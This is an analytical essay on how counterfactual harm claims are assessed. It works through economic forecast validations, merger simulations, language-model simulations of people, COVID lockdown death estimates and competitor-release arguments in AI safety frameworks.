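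The contrast with a single decision-maker explains the result. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows that some counterfactuals about a lone decision-maker are identified even when the payoffs are not. For example, researchers can determine from records how a firm would respond to a known extra cost, but generally not how it would respond to a change in the way its circumstances evolve. In a game, a rival's behaviour is part of those circumstances, so even a simple extra cost changes them. In 2017, Kalouptsidi and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that this prevents identification of practically every relevant counterfactual about such games.

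One approach is to calculate bounds, as Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) do for individual decision-makers in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They apply the bounds to export subsidies. An earlier study had ranked subsidies for the cost of starting to export as the worst of three types. That ranking holds under weaker assumptions than the earlier study made, but only if the amount a firm recovers when it stops exporting does not vary with circumstances. Without that assumption, the lowest-ranked subsidy could be the best.

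More varied data can also help if the variation is large enough. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, note that even tiny differences in a rival's entry probability across settings, such as 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, can in principle identify payoffs. But if the variation shrinks tenfold, an equally precise estimate needs at least a hundred times as much data. They examined 241 US air routes on which both American and Southwest appear. Southwest was active 95.4% of the time, so there was little evidence of how American behaves without it. Even the most precisely measured effect involving the rival had an interval about six times as wide as the whole range of observed behaviour.

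### Which alternatives were open

A causal model lets an analyst set any variable to any value, including values that no one involved could have brought about. *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals* (Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield, 2026) gives the example of an automated system that sounds an alarm but leaves too little time for the human operator to abort. In the model, setting "operator aborts" to "yes" prevents the accident, so the operator appears responsible. Because the operator never had that option, it is more useful to ask who set the response time.

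Chakraborty and colleagues keep the ordinary causal model and add a test for whether an alternative was feasible. Someone has to produce a sequence of actions that would have led to it, and each action must meet three conditions:

- the person or body taking it has authority over the variable that it changes;
- they have the time, money or other resources that it uses up;
- the rules permit it, given what they could observe at that moment.

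Their main example is a system that stops only if at least k of n people approve (with k at least 2) while a time window is open. During an attack, nobody approves and the system suffers a loss. In the model, setting "system stopped" to "yes" would prevent the loss, but no single person could have stopped the system. Any k of them could have stopped it together if the window was open and each had the resources to approve, but after the window closed, even all n could not have.

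A claim that an institution could have acted differently is easier to check when it comes with a sequence of steps the institution could have taken. Checking a proposed sequence only requires going through its steps, even though finding one can be very hard. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that finding a feasible sequence of limited length is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. If a family argues that a hospital should have switched off an AI system that day, one can ask them who had the authority and what procedure would have allowed it. The answer depends on how well the rules are described, and staff sometimes bend rules in an emergency.

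People could have chosen a feasible alternative, but they would not necessarily have done so. Sometimes, though, feasibility is enough to predict what they would have done. If rival A could not have obtained a required licence in time, only rival B could have replaced the AI firm, and the customer gained 10. If both rivals held licences, the harm of 20 is still possible.

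## How accurately human and institutional responses can be predicted

Verifying a counterfactual claim usually means predicting which of several possible choices people would have made, although a fact such as a missing licence can sometimes settle which rival would have entered a market. Researchers can't check such a prediction directly, but they can test the same kind of model on a change that took place, as long as they fitted it to data from before the change or from people the change didn't reach. The Lucas critique is a reason to expect errors, and the record so far is mixed. Some forecasts of average behaviour have been remarkably accurate, but the averages often hid large errors.

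### A school subsidy forecast without any subsidised families

In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. The payments were about a quarter of an average family's income. To measure the effect, the programme randomly assigned 320 villages to take part and 186 to serve as controls. In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) tried to forecast the result using only data from families who had received no payments, either because they lived in control villages or because the payments had not yet started.

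These families had never faced anything like a payment for going to school. But sending an older child to school cost the family the wage that child could have earned, and wages varied with age, sex and distance from a city. Paying a family 100 pesos for a child's attendance changes the trade-off between school and work in the same way as lowering the child's wage by 100 pesos, except that the payment leaves the family richer. Todd and Wolpin assumed that parents plan ahead, deciding each year whether to have another baby and whether each child goes to school, works or stays at home. They estimated the preferences that best explained the recorded choices, added the subsidy to each family's budget, and calculated what the family would then decide.

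The forecasts for 1998, the first school year with payments, came out like this:

| Children in the subsidised villages | Predicted attendance compared with observed |
|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–15 | within 0.5 points |
| Boys aged 12–15 | within 0.8 points |
| Girls aged 14–15 | 6.0 points too low |
| Boys aged 14–15 | 4.4 points too high |
| Girls aged 12–15 behind in school who had finished sixth grade | 7.2 points too high |
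| Boys aged 12–15 behind in school who had finished sixth grade | 8.4 points too high |

The predictions in the first two rows are impressive, since about three quarters of these children attended and the model could have been wrong by tens of points. The errors are larger for the narrower groups, although some of those groups are small (only 78 girls were aged 14–15).

A model can predict attendance accurately and still misjudge the subsidy's effect on it. For girls aged 12–15, the experiment put the effect at between 7.9 and 10.3 percentage points, depending on the method of comparison, and the model forecast 10.1 for girls in the subsidised villages. For boys, the measured effects were smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero, but the model predicted about as large a gain as for girls, even though its forecast of boys' attendance was nearly perfect. This can happen because the effect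 is the difference between attendance with and without the subsidy, and for this age group the model tended to put attendance without it a few points too low. A harm claim is also about a difference, so a model used to assess one needs to predict what people would do without the change as well as what they do after it.

Todd and Wolpin also used the model to predict effects the experiment could not measure. They predicted that children would gain about half a year of schooling if the programme had existed since their parents' marriage, and that a bonus for finishing ninth grade would cost about 50% more than the actual programme but raise average schooling by less. These forecasts are harder to trust than the one-year forecasts. When the model simulated families from marriage onwards, its attendance rates for 12- to 15-year-olds without a subsidy were 6 to 10 percentage points too low. The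 model also holds children's wages fixed, although wages would probably rise if many children left work for school.

### Painkiller prices after a merger

Competition authorities have to judge a merger before it happens, and many use simulations. A merger simulation starts by estimating from past sales how customers switch between products when prices change. It then infers each firm's costs from its prices, which requires an assumption about how firms compete, known as their conduct. The standard assumption is Bertrand competition, in which each firm sets the prices that earn it the most given its rivals' prices. Finally, the simulation recalculates all prices with the merging firms under one owner. These prices are usually higher, because the owner keeps customers who switch from one of the merging firms to the other.

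In 2009 GlaxoSmithKline bought AstraZeneca Tika, its only competitor in Sweden for painkillers containing paracetamol. In *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, Björnerstedt and Verboven (2013) compared the later price changes with a simulation they had made for the Swedish competition authority during its investigation. They had chosen their model before anyone knew the outcome, but they calculated the figures for individual firms and rival products afterwards.

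| Average price | Predicted change | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol (both merging firms) | +34% | +42% |
| AstraZeneca Tika | +21% | +43% |
| GSK | +60% | +46% |
| Ibuprofen (rivals) | +0.7% | +0.1% |
| Aspirin (rivals) | +0.8% | +11% |

An error of 8 points on a rise of 42% is good for a forecast of this kind, but the average combines two larger errors in opposite directions. The model predicted that GSK's prices would rise much more than its partner's, because in the model GSK had the smaller market share and the thinner profit margin, and a merger evens out the margins. In reality, the two rose by nearly the same percentage. The model also failed to predict how aspirin sellers would respond. Paracetamol lost 3.3 percentage points of the market instead of the predicted 7.1, and aspirin lost customers instead of gaining them.

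The 34% was also one of several forecasts. A second standard demand model, fitted to the same sales, gave 13%. Björnerstedt and Verboven preferred the first model partly because the profit margins it implied were roughly consistent with the costs the companies had reported. Assuming the merger cut costs by a quarter, the preferred model predicted a price rise of only 5%. The authority approved the merger, expecting the coming deregulation of pharmacies to bring new competition.

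Even the observed effect depends on a baseline, because the merger was not the only change at the time. The medicines regulator had required smaller packs of paracetamol and aspirin, and the merged firm raised its price by selling 20 tablets for almost the price of 30. The merger raised the price of paracetamol by 42% if it would otherwise have followed ibuprofen prices, or by 29% if it would have followed aspirin prices. The simulated increase of 34% lies between these estimates.

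### Demand, costs or conduct

A merger forecast can fail because it wrongly predicts how customers will respond, how the merger will change costs, or how firms will compete. Peters (2006), in *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, tried to separate these sources of error for five American airline mergers of the 1980s. Standard simulations did not generally forecast fares accurately. According to Werden, Froeb and Scheffman (2004), in *A Daubert Discipline for Merger Simulation*, they predicted smaller price effects than actually occurred. Peters then added post-merger data to the model to see how much of the error each factor could explain. In an earlier version of the study, he found that new competitors and shifts in demand usually explained little, while changes in costs or conduct explained most of the remaining error. He concluded that firms' departures from the assumed conduct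 were an important source of error. Linder (2023), in *Merger Simulation Evaluation in the U.S. Airline Industry*, repeated the analysis for three later mergers, including Delta's with Northwest, and found much the same.

But Peters also found that simulated prices changed a lot with the choice of demand model, as they did in Sweden. So customers may have behaved much as before, while the economist's model of their behavior was still a source of error.

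Even after a merger, its effects on firms' costs are hard to separate from its effects on how they compete. Aryal, Chattopadhyaya and Ciliberto (2025), in *Bridging Retrospective and Prospective Merger Analyses*, studied three airline mergers between 2008 and 2013, after which fares stayed roughly stable. Their simulation predicted that fares would fall by 2.9% to 5.1% if the merged airlines achieved the largest plausible cost savings and competed as before. Either the savings were small, or they were large but offset by weaker competition, and fares alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

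Aryal and colleagues also show that the measured effects of mergers can depend heavily on the method used. An influential method, which compares merger routes with similar unaffected routes, gives an estimated fare cut of 4% to 7.5%. When they used a version that relies less on assuming that the two kinds of route follow the same trend, the price effect almost disappeared. An economist who tests a simulation against such a figure is therefore comparing two estimated counterfactuals.

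Merger simulations can predict prices more accurately when data inform the assumption about how firms compete. *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (2025) compares a standard simulation, which assumes Bertrand competition, with a flexible machine-learning model of how firms set prices. The standard simulation predicted an average price rise of 6.7%, pulled up by a few markets close to monopoly where it predicted rises of up to 40%. The flexible model predicted an average rise of 2.2%. Its mean squared error against the prices that followed was 67, compared with 366 for the standard simulation.

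The largest test so far, *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026), covers 101 mergers between makers of packaged consumer goods. It found that simulations typically predicted larger price changes than the ones that followed, but were better than simpler screening rules at identifying the mergers that raised prices a lot. Part of the overprediction could come from selection, since the authorities often had reason to think the mergers that went ahead were harmless, and nobody can observe the prices that blocked mergers would have produced.

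The forecasts were too low for the airlines of the 1980s and too high for packaged goods, so an analyst cannot fix a forecast by adding or subtracting a standard correction. The average merger is also a poor guide to a particular one. In *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman (2023) estimate that consumer-goods mergers change prices by between −0.6% and 1.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 to 7 percentage points.

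### Language models as stand-ins for people

Economic models need data on similar choices and a theory of what people want, but language models seem to need neither, since one can describe a person and a situation and ask what the person would do. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large test in which GPT-4 simulated the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions for 476 treatment effects correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, and the correlation was no lower for unpublished experiments, which could not have been in its training data.

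That result is about which treatments work better than others. Correlation ignores scale, so predictions that are all exactly double the true effects still score a perfect 1, and GPT-4's predicted effects did tend to be too large. This may not matter to someone choosing between two leaflets, but someone using the predictions to estimate how much harm a leaflet did would tend to overestimate it.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) tested how well a language model can predict individuals' survey answers. Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each, then had the model use each person's transcript to answer survey questions as that person. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, a score of 85% would mean the model got 68% of the answers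 right.

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test. The researchers built "digital twins" of members of an American survey panel from their many earlier answers, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answer and the twin's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's. Detailed personal data made the twins better at predicting which people would score higher than others, but hardly improved predictions of a person's exact answer or of the group's average.

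The two studies of individuals conflict less than they appear to. Many survey questions have an answer that most people give, and a model can match a large share of responses by always predicting that answer, without any information about how respondents differ. The answer to a question about a particular clinician depends on those differences. Newer language models may do better than those tested, but a high match rate alone would not show it.

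### Leaders and institutions

Unlike members of a survey panel, who can be compared with thousands of similar people, a union executive or a legislature is one of a kind, and it often has reasons to mislead others about its plans. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on 1,417 questions about events in late 2025, including government policy, court cases and diplomacy. The agents could search a frozen collection of web pages from the time of each question, and they used models trained before October 2025, so they couldn't know the answers.

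The best single agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had a Brier score of 0.131. This is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, so 0 is perfect and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The team's more elaborate system reached 0.119. Expert human forecasters then reviewed 130 of the Opus agent's worst forecasts, chosen either for their error or for how far they fell short of the better system. The experts considered most of the 130 to be of high quality. A well-reasoned forecast can still score badly, since events with a probability of 20% happen one time in five. The experts found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24 of the forecasts. Some came from the mechanics of forecasting, such as relying on a past frequency after the process behind it had changed. The errors about the world mainly concerned the incentives of political and business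 leaders and whether those leaders would do what they had announced.

One of the questions was whether Nigeria's university lecturers' union would declare a nationwide strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. The union had already begun a two-week warning strike and threatened an indefinite one, and its president promised "no going back". In two runs, the Opus agent gave the strike a 72% and a 75% chance. The better system gave it 30%, on the grounds that negotiators had made progress on five of seven demands, the union usually gave the government a few weeks' grace after suspending a warning strike, and universities close for Christmas. The union suspended the warning strike on October 22 and signed an agreement in December that included a 40% pay rise.

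The Opus agent had mistaken a bargaining position for a commitment. At the same press conference, the union's president had also said that members would meet again to decide when to begin an indefinite strike. The agent noted this in its research but left it out of its final analysis. Another question was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a recycling and reuse bill that it had repeatedly scheduled but never voted on. The agent put the chance at about a third, and the better system put it at 70%. The house passed the bill. Liptay and colleagues classify this error as a misjudgment of incentives.

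Simulating a baseline that involves an institution requires the same judgments with less evidence. A company may claim that it would have switched off a faulty AI system if someone had warned it. Its published policy is only limited evidence for this, as the union's escalation plan was for the strike. Forecasters of the real strike could at least follow the negotiations. The world where the company received the warning never happened, so there are no negotiations, lobbying or leaks from it to examine.

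### What observed choices imply about a new setting

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves how far, under generous assumptions, observing an AI agent in one setting can help predict what it will do when something about that setting changes. The agent always picks the action with the highest expected utility according to an internal causal model, which correctly predicts what each action leads to in the original setting. Observers have unlimited data on the circumstances, actions, outcomes and utilities there, and only the internal model is hidden from them.

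In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called F and G, and aims for the best average health. Blood pressure also matters, and 40% of patients have it at a certain level. Among these patients, G works for everyone and F for half. Now suppose that all patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at this level. G looks like the obvious choice, but the following two internal models both fit everything the observers have seen:

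| Share of patients who would do well if all had this blood pressure | Treatment F | Treatment G | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal model | 20% | 80% | G |
| Second internal model | 80% | 40% | F |

The models differ about the other 60% of patients, whom the observers never saw at this blood pressure. G already works for 40% of all patients in the data, so it would work for at least that many. F already works for 20% at this level and might work for all of the remaining 60%, so it could work for as many as 80%. An observer cannot rule out F, because 80% is above the 40% minimum for G.

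By the theorem, observers can rule out an action exactly when some other action is better even in the least favourable case. Suppose that, of every 100 patients given each treatment, 80 already had this blood pressure. With G, 70 of the 100 had it and were treated successfully, and with F, 20 did. In the new setting, G would then work for at least 70% of patients and F for at most 40% (the 20 successes plus the 20 patients never seen at this blood pressure), so the agent would certainly not choose F. If the new condition was equally common under both actions and observers know nothing else about the patient, they can rule out an action only if the condition already held in more than half of the cases they watched. If it was rarer, more data of the same kind would not help.

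Observing the agent in several settings tightens the limits, as does partial knowledge of which variables influence which. If observers know only that a mechanism has changed, and not how, they can rule out nothing. They also can infer only a range for the agent's own estimate of the harm it does, based on its choices.

People are harder to predict than this agent. Bellot and colleagues show that if an agent doesn't notice small differences in utility, observers need stronger evidence to rule anything out. If the agent's real goal differs from the one observers measure, and they don't know how the two are related, they can't infer anything about its behaviour in a new setting from its behaviour in the old one. The forecasting agents' trouble with leaders' incentives is a practical example.

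Prediction is still possible despite the theorem. Todd and Wolpin accurately predicted girls' school attendance under a subsidy that no family in their data had ever received. The recorded choices alone would not have been enough, so they added assumptions, above all that parents weigh a school subsidy against a child's wage as they would any other money. Such an assumption can be reasonable and can pass a test, as it did for girls.

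### Responses that never occurred

All of these tests compare a prediction with observed behaviour, such as whether families in the subsidised villages sent their children to school or what price the merged firm set. Researchers could not check what a given family would have done that year without the subsidy, or what GSK would have charged that month if it had remained independent. The Mexican experiment comes closest, because the control villages show how similar families behaved, but it provides only averages.

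As with the two treatments that had the same survival rate, averages do not show who gained and who lost. A subsidy that raises girls' attendance from 65% to 75% may have brought 10 girls in 100 into school, or brought in 35 and led 25 others to leave. Paying for attendance could take a child out of school because families divide work among their children. In Todd and Wolpin's simulation of the ninth-grade bonus, more children finished ninth grade, but the share completing at least sixth grade fell below its level without any subsidy, apparently because parents gave some children more schooling and others less. If the bonus had gone ahead, a child who left early might have had a real grievance, and a forecast that was right about both completion rates would not have identified that child.

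## How errors about other actors change a harm judgment

One competent forecasting system estimated a 30% chance of a lecturers' strike in Nigeria, while another estimated more than 70%. A much smaller disagreement about what another actor would have done can change the judgment of an action from beneficial to harmful.

Suppose an AI system fills in a person's application for housing support, and the result is worth 50 to that person. Without the AI, an adviser at a local charity would have filled it in with probability q. The adviser is more thorough, so the result would have been worth 80. Otherwise nobody would have filled it in, and the person would have got 0.

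The AI leaves the person 30 worse off if the adviser would have done the job, and 50 better off if not. The formulas for harm and benefit then give:

Expected harm = 30q

Expected benefit = 50(1 − q)

Net effect = 50(1 − q) − 30q = 50 − 80q

| Probability that the adviser would have done it (q) | Expected harm | Expected benefit | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 25 | +10 |
| 0.625 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 0 |
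| 0.75 | 22.5 | 12.5 | −10 |

An analyst who thinks q is 0.5 will report that the AI makes people like this better off by 10 on average. If q is really 0.75, the AI makes them worse off by 10. More tests of the AI would not reveal the mistake, because the analyst may have measured the AI's work perfectly and been wrong only about the adviser.

An error of 0.1 in q changes the net effect by 8. If an estimate of q can be off by that much in either direction, the sign of the net effect is certain only when the estimate is below 0.525 or above 0.725. A penalty on harm increases the effect of such errors. *Counterfactual Harm* proposes that a cautious agent subtract a multiple of the expected harm from the expected utility. If the multiple is 1, the AI's advantage over the baseline becomes 50 − 110q, which is already negative at q = 0.5, and an error of 0.1 changes it by 11.

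Some disputes about q arise because people use different baselines. If the AI had been unavailable for this one application, the charity would have been as it is today, perhaps with few advisers because most people now use the AI, and q might be 0.5. If nobody had ever released the AI, the charity might have kept all its advisers, and q might be 0.75. Both estimates can be right, in which case the AI is helpful under one baseline and harmful under the other.

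### Noise that counts as harm

Expected harm is proportional to q, so if an analyst overestimates q for some people and underestimates it for others by the same amount, the estimate of total harm is still correct. Errors about how well off people would have been don't cancel in this way.

Suppose that the AI changed nothing. The person got 50 with it and would have got exactly 50 from the adviser. A simulator estimates the second figure with a normally distributed error ε, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of s. When the error is negative, the adviser's work looks worse than the AI's, and the harm formula records 0. When the error is positive, the formula records all of it as harm. The average size of a normal error, ignoring its sign, is about 0.8s. Only half the errors count, so the average measured harm is

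E[max(0, ε)] = s/√(2π) ≈ 0.4s.

With s = 10, the analyst finds an average harm of 4 where there was none. The same errors produce an average measured benefit of 4, so the net effect averages zero. In a study of 10,000 people with independent errors, the average net effect would typically be within about 0.1 of zero. The average harm would still be 4, and the large sample would make that wrong figure look precise.

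The inert pill from earlier also appeared to harm people, because the simulator drew new background factors for the second run. Here the simulator may handle the background factors correctly but have only an imprecise estimate of how good the adviser's work would have been.

The size of the error depends on what the AI really did. With s = 10 again:

| True effect of the AI | True harm | Average measured harm |
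|---|---|---|
| 20 better | 0 | 0.1 |
| 10 better | 0 | 0.8 |
| No difference | 0 | 4.0 |
| 10 worse | 10 | 10.8 |
| 20 worse | 20 | 20.1 |

An analyst therefore can't fix the problem by subtracting 4 from every result. The excess is largest where the AI made little difference, which may be true for most users of a popular system. It also distorts comparisons. If two AI systems harm nobody, but one works in a field where people's behaviour is twice as hard to predict, that system will appear to do twice as much harm. Any errors that average zero, normal or not, can raise the average measured harm but can't lower it.

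A simulator can also err in the other direction by leaving out real variation. Suppose q is 0.5 and the analyst replaces the two possible baselines, 80 and 0, with their average, 40. The AI's 50 is better than 40, so the analyst finds no harm, although the expected harm is 15. The net effect is still correct at +10. The digital twins in the mega-study had this weakness, since their answers varied less than the answers of the people they represented.

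### Chains of responses

The adviser's decision would have affected other people, who would have affected others in turn. Suppose that each person the adviser helps tells their neighbours about the scheme, and that for every person helped, 1.5 more apply in the next round. An analyst who is wrong by 10 people about the first round will be wrong by 15 about the second. In general, if each response passes on g times the error before it, an initial error e grows or shrinks to e × gⁿ after n responses. For an initial error of 10:

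| Error passed on by each response (g) | After 1 response | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 76 | 577 |

The spurious harm from noise grows at the same rate. If the 10 is the standard deviation of the error in people's welfare, the spurious harm is about 30 after five responses with g = 1.5, up from 4. Carrying bounds through the steps instead of a single estimate avoids false precision, but the bounds widen too.

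Errors die out when people or institutions make up for one another's failures. Suppose that the charity has a supervisor who notices 80% of the applications that the adviser would have missed, and gives them to an equally good colleague. The probability that somebody at the charity does the job is then q + 0.8(1 − q):

| Estimate of q | Someone at the charity does it | Net effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|
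| 0.5 | 0.90 | −22 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | −26 |

The supervisor reduces the error in q from 0.25 to 0.05, and the AI makes people worse off on either estimate. The analyst needs to know only a little about the supervisor, because even with q at 0.5, the AI counts as harmful if the supervisor catches more than a quarter of the missed applications.

This works only if the supervisor wouldn't miss an application for the same reason the adviser did. A supervisor who learns about applications from the adviser's list will miss the ones the adviser forgot to write down. The replacement also has to be about as good as the original. In the market with room for one of two rivals, one of them was going to enter, but whether the customer gained or lost still depended on which one.

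Most real chains include some responses that amplify an error and others that correct it. In an epidemic, each infection leads to more infections, but rising deaths make people more careful. The judgment of a government's measures can depend heavily on how an analyst models that caution.

### Three million deaths averted

In March 2020 European governments closed schools, banned public events and, in most countries, ordered people to stay at home. Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* that these measures had prevented 3.1 million deaths in 11 countries by 4 May (interval 2.8 to 3.5 million).

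"Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe" worked backwards from recorded deaths to infections, and then to the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects. In its model, R could change only when a government introduced a measure. R started at about 3.8 on average and ended at 0.66. To simulate a Europe without the measures, the paper kept R at its starting value in each country and calculated how many people would have died.

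This resembles setting q to 0 in the housing example, because nobody in the simulated Europe does anything to replace the missing government action. Flaxman and colleagues called the scenario "illustrative only" and wrote that R would have fallen somewhat even without any measures, so the model overstates the deaths. They also noted an error in the opposite direction: the model leaves out the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would have caused. They still considered the estimate plausible, because it changed little under other assumptions about the time between infections and the time from symptoms to death. But those checks didn't vary how people would have behaved. In the Imperial College London press release *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*, Flaxman said it was clear that the measures had "saved about 3.1 million lives".

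The assumption matters so much because infections multiply. The table shows the effect of a 5% error in R, starting from 1,000 infections and ignoring the fact that an epidemic eventually runs out of people to infect:

| | New infections in the fifth round | The same if R is 5% lower |
|---|---|---|
| R = 3.8 | 792,000 | 613,000 |
| R = 0.66 | 125 | 97 |

The percentage error is the same in both rows, but with R at 0.66 it amounts to only a few dozen people. In Flaxman and colleagues' results, the uncertainty about infections was likewise large early on and shrank once R fell. In the simulated Europe without measures, R never falls, so errors about behaviour keep growing. If people's own caution had halved R to 1.9, the fifth round would have been 32 times smaller.

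The published critiques mostly concern an earlier step, estimating how much of the fall in R the measures caused. Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, reran the original code and examined Sweden, the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown. Swedish deaths implied that R had fallen below 1 there too. The model allowed the last measure in each country to have its own effect. In Sweden this was a ban on public events, which the model estimated had cut R by 71%, compared with less than 2% for similar bans elsewhere. When Soltesz and colleagues used other reasonable definitions of the Swedish measures, most of the effect moved to whichever measure now came last. They accepted that the measures had slowed the virus, but concluded that each one's contribution could not be determined from the data.

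In a reply published alongside the critique, Flaxman and five co-authors conceded that they should have been more explicit about Sweden, which had relied on voluntary distancing, but maintained that lockdown had the largest effect. Even in a simpler version of the model, in which each measure has the same effect in every country, lockdown had a 76% probability of being the most effective measure. In the other versions they compared, the probability was at least 96%. They also simulated epidemics in which people changed their behaviour for reasons not included in the model, and the model still recovered the true effects of the official measures.

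That test is weaker than it looks because the hidden change came at a random time. In March 2020 the public and governments were reacting to the same news, so voluntary caution probably began at about the same time as the official measures. Changes that happen together are the hardest to separate, and a model in which R moves only on policy dates will attribute both to the policy.

Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, refitted the model for England and let R vary smoothly over time. In the refitted model, infections began to fall before the first lockdown. Using a simpler method, they found a similar pattern in most of the ten countries they examined, though they thought lockdowns had made the waves subside faster. They also found a rare case where a prediction of what would happen without a lockdown could be checked. Another Imperial College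 study had predicted about 35,000 deaths in Sweden's first wave if the whole population kept its distance without a full lockdown. Sweden had fewer than 6,000. That prediction came from a different model, so its error doesn't refute the 3.1 million, but it shows that a prediction of this kind can be about six times too high.

Flaxman and four colleagues, in a response printed with the paper by Wood and colleagues, objected that assuming smooth changes is no more realistic than assuming abrupt ones. They simulated an epidemic in which infections suddenly dropped to zero, and the method that assumes smooth changes dated the peak five days too early. They asked for evidence beyond deaths, such as data on people's movements. Wood and colleagues had some from a survey of a random sample of people in England, in which those with antibodies reported when their symptoms began. Those dates also put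 the peak before the lockdown.

Even if infections were already falling, they might not have kept falling without a lockdown. Mike Tildesley, an epidemiologist who contributed to the same discussion, argued that telling the British public that no lockdown was needed would probably have made people relax. So how careful people would have been depends on what the government would have told them. "No lockdown" could mean a government that issued urgent warnings or one that told everybody not to worry, and deaths could have differed greatly between the two. The figure of 3.1 million instead comes from comparing what happened with a Europe in which people carried on as before while the deaths mounted.

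### Would a competitor have released it anyway?

An AI developer can defend a risky release by saying that a competitor would have released a similar system anyway. Let q now be the probability that this is true. Suppose criminals misuse the system and cause the public 100 units of harm, and that a competitor's system would have led to the same harm. The expected harm of the release is then 100(1 − q). A developer who estimates q at 0.9 will report a harm of 10, but if q is really 0.5, the expected harm is 50.

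In the housing example, a high q made the AI look worse because the adviser would have done a better job, but here it makes the developer look better. If the competitor would have been more careless, a high q can make the release a net benefit. Suppose misuse of the competitor's system would have caused a harm of 150. The release then prevents a further harm of 50 whenever the competitor would otherwise have gone ahead. Its net effect is 50q − 100(1 − q) = 150q − 100, which is negative when q is below two thirds and positive above it. This calculation assumes that the competitor would have released its system instead of the developer's. If the competitor releases its system in either case, the developer's release prevents no harm.

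OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a narrower version of the argument. The framework, whose second version dates from April 2025, describes the safeguards that OpenAI requires for models capable of enabling severe harm, for example through cyberattacks. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". The framework attaches several conditions:

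- OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the other developer has done this.
- It must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It must acknowledge the change publicly.
- Its own safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's, and it must share evidence of this.

The staff group that reviews safeguards also has to consider "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models from other companies that have reached the same level of capability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced this version of the framework, says more briefly that "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. By then the company was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's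 *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The best argument for the clause is that it applies only after a competitor's release, so nobody has to forecast whether the release will happen. OpenAI cannot lower its safeguards just because it expects a competitor to be careless. Safeguards also have drawbacks, such as refusing legitimate requests, and they prevent less harm when criminals can get the same help elsewhere. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, a news summary, reports OpenAI's view in December 2026 that a company holding back alone can also lose ground to its rivals. If those rivals are less careful, its restraint may leave the public no safer.

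Even after confirming the release, OpenAI still has to judge how many of the people who would misuse its model would otherwise have used the competitor's. If the competitor's model is weaker, more expensive or harder to obtain, some of them would have given up. OpenAI makes this judgment itself, its leadership makes the final decision, and a high estimate would be convenient for the company. It also has to rely on public evidence about the competitor's safeguards, and that evidence may be incomplete. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it, and the framework mentions the danger of "a race to the bottom on safety".

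Competitors also respond to one another. If several developers adopted the same clause, one careless release could allow all of them to relax their protections. Each could stay slightly more protective than the careless developer and conclude that its own change added little risk, even though the changes together added a lot.

The same problem arises even when nobody misjudges q. Suppose two developers release equally dangerous systems, and either system alone would have caused the public the same loss of 100. Each developer can truthfully say that the other would have released its system anyway, so each has an expected harm of 0. The public has still lost 100. To measure that loss, an analyst has to use a baseline in which neither developer releases a system.

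Such a baseline is plausible. eWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. A competitor that had expected OpenAI to stay on schedule would have set q too high, at least for the next few months. A delay matters because a release six months before a competitor's exposes the public to six more months of misuse. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "collective action among frontier labs" and government incentives to pace development. If such efforts can work, q depends partly on what developers and governments decide to do, and a developer that treats q as fixed ignores its own influence on the others.

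A developer that can't estimate q well could publish the harm for a range of values. With equal costs of 100, a range from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a harm of between 10 and 50. Readers could then see how much of the defence depends on the competitor. A safety proof can instead use the worst value of q. Here that is 0, which makes the developer responsible for the full 100. In the housing example the worst value is 1, because the person then certainly loses the adviser's better work.

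## What a formal proof of low harm establishes

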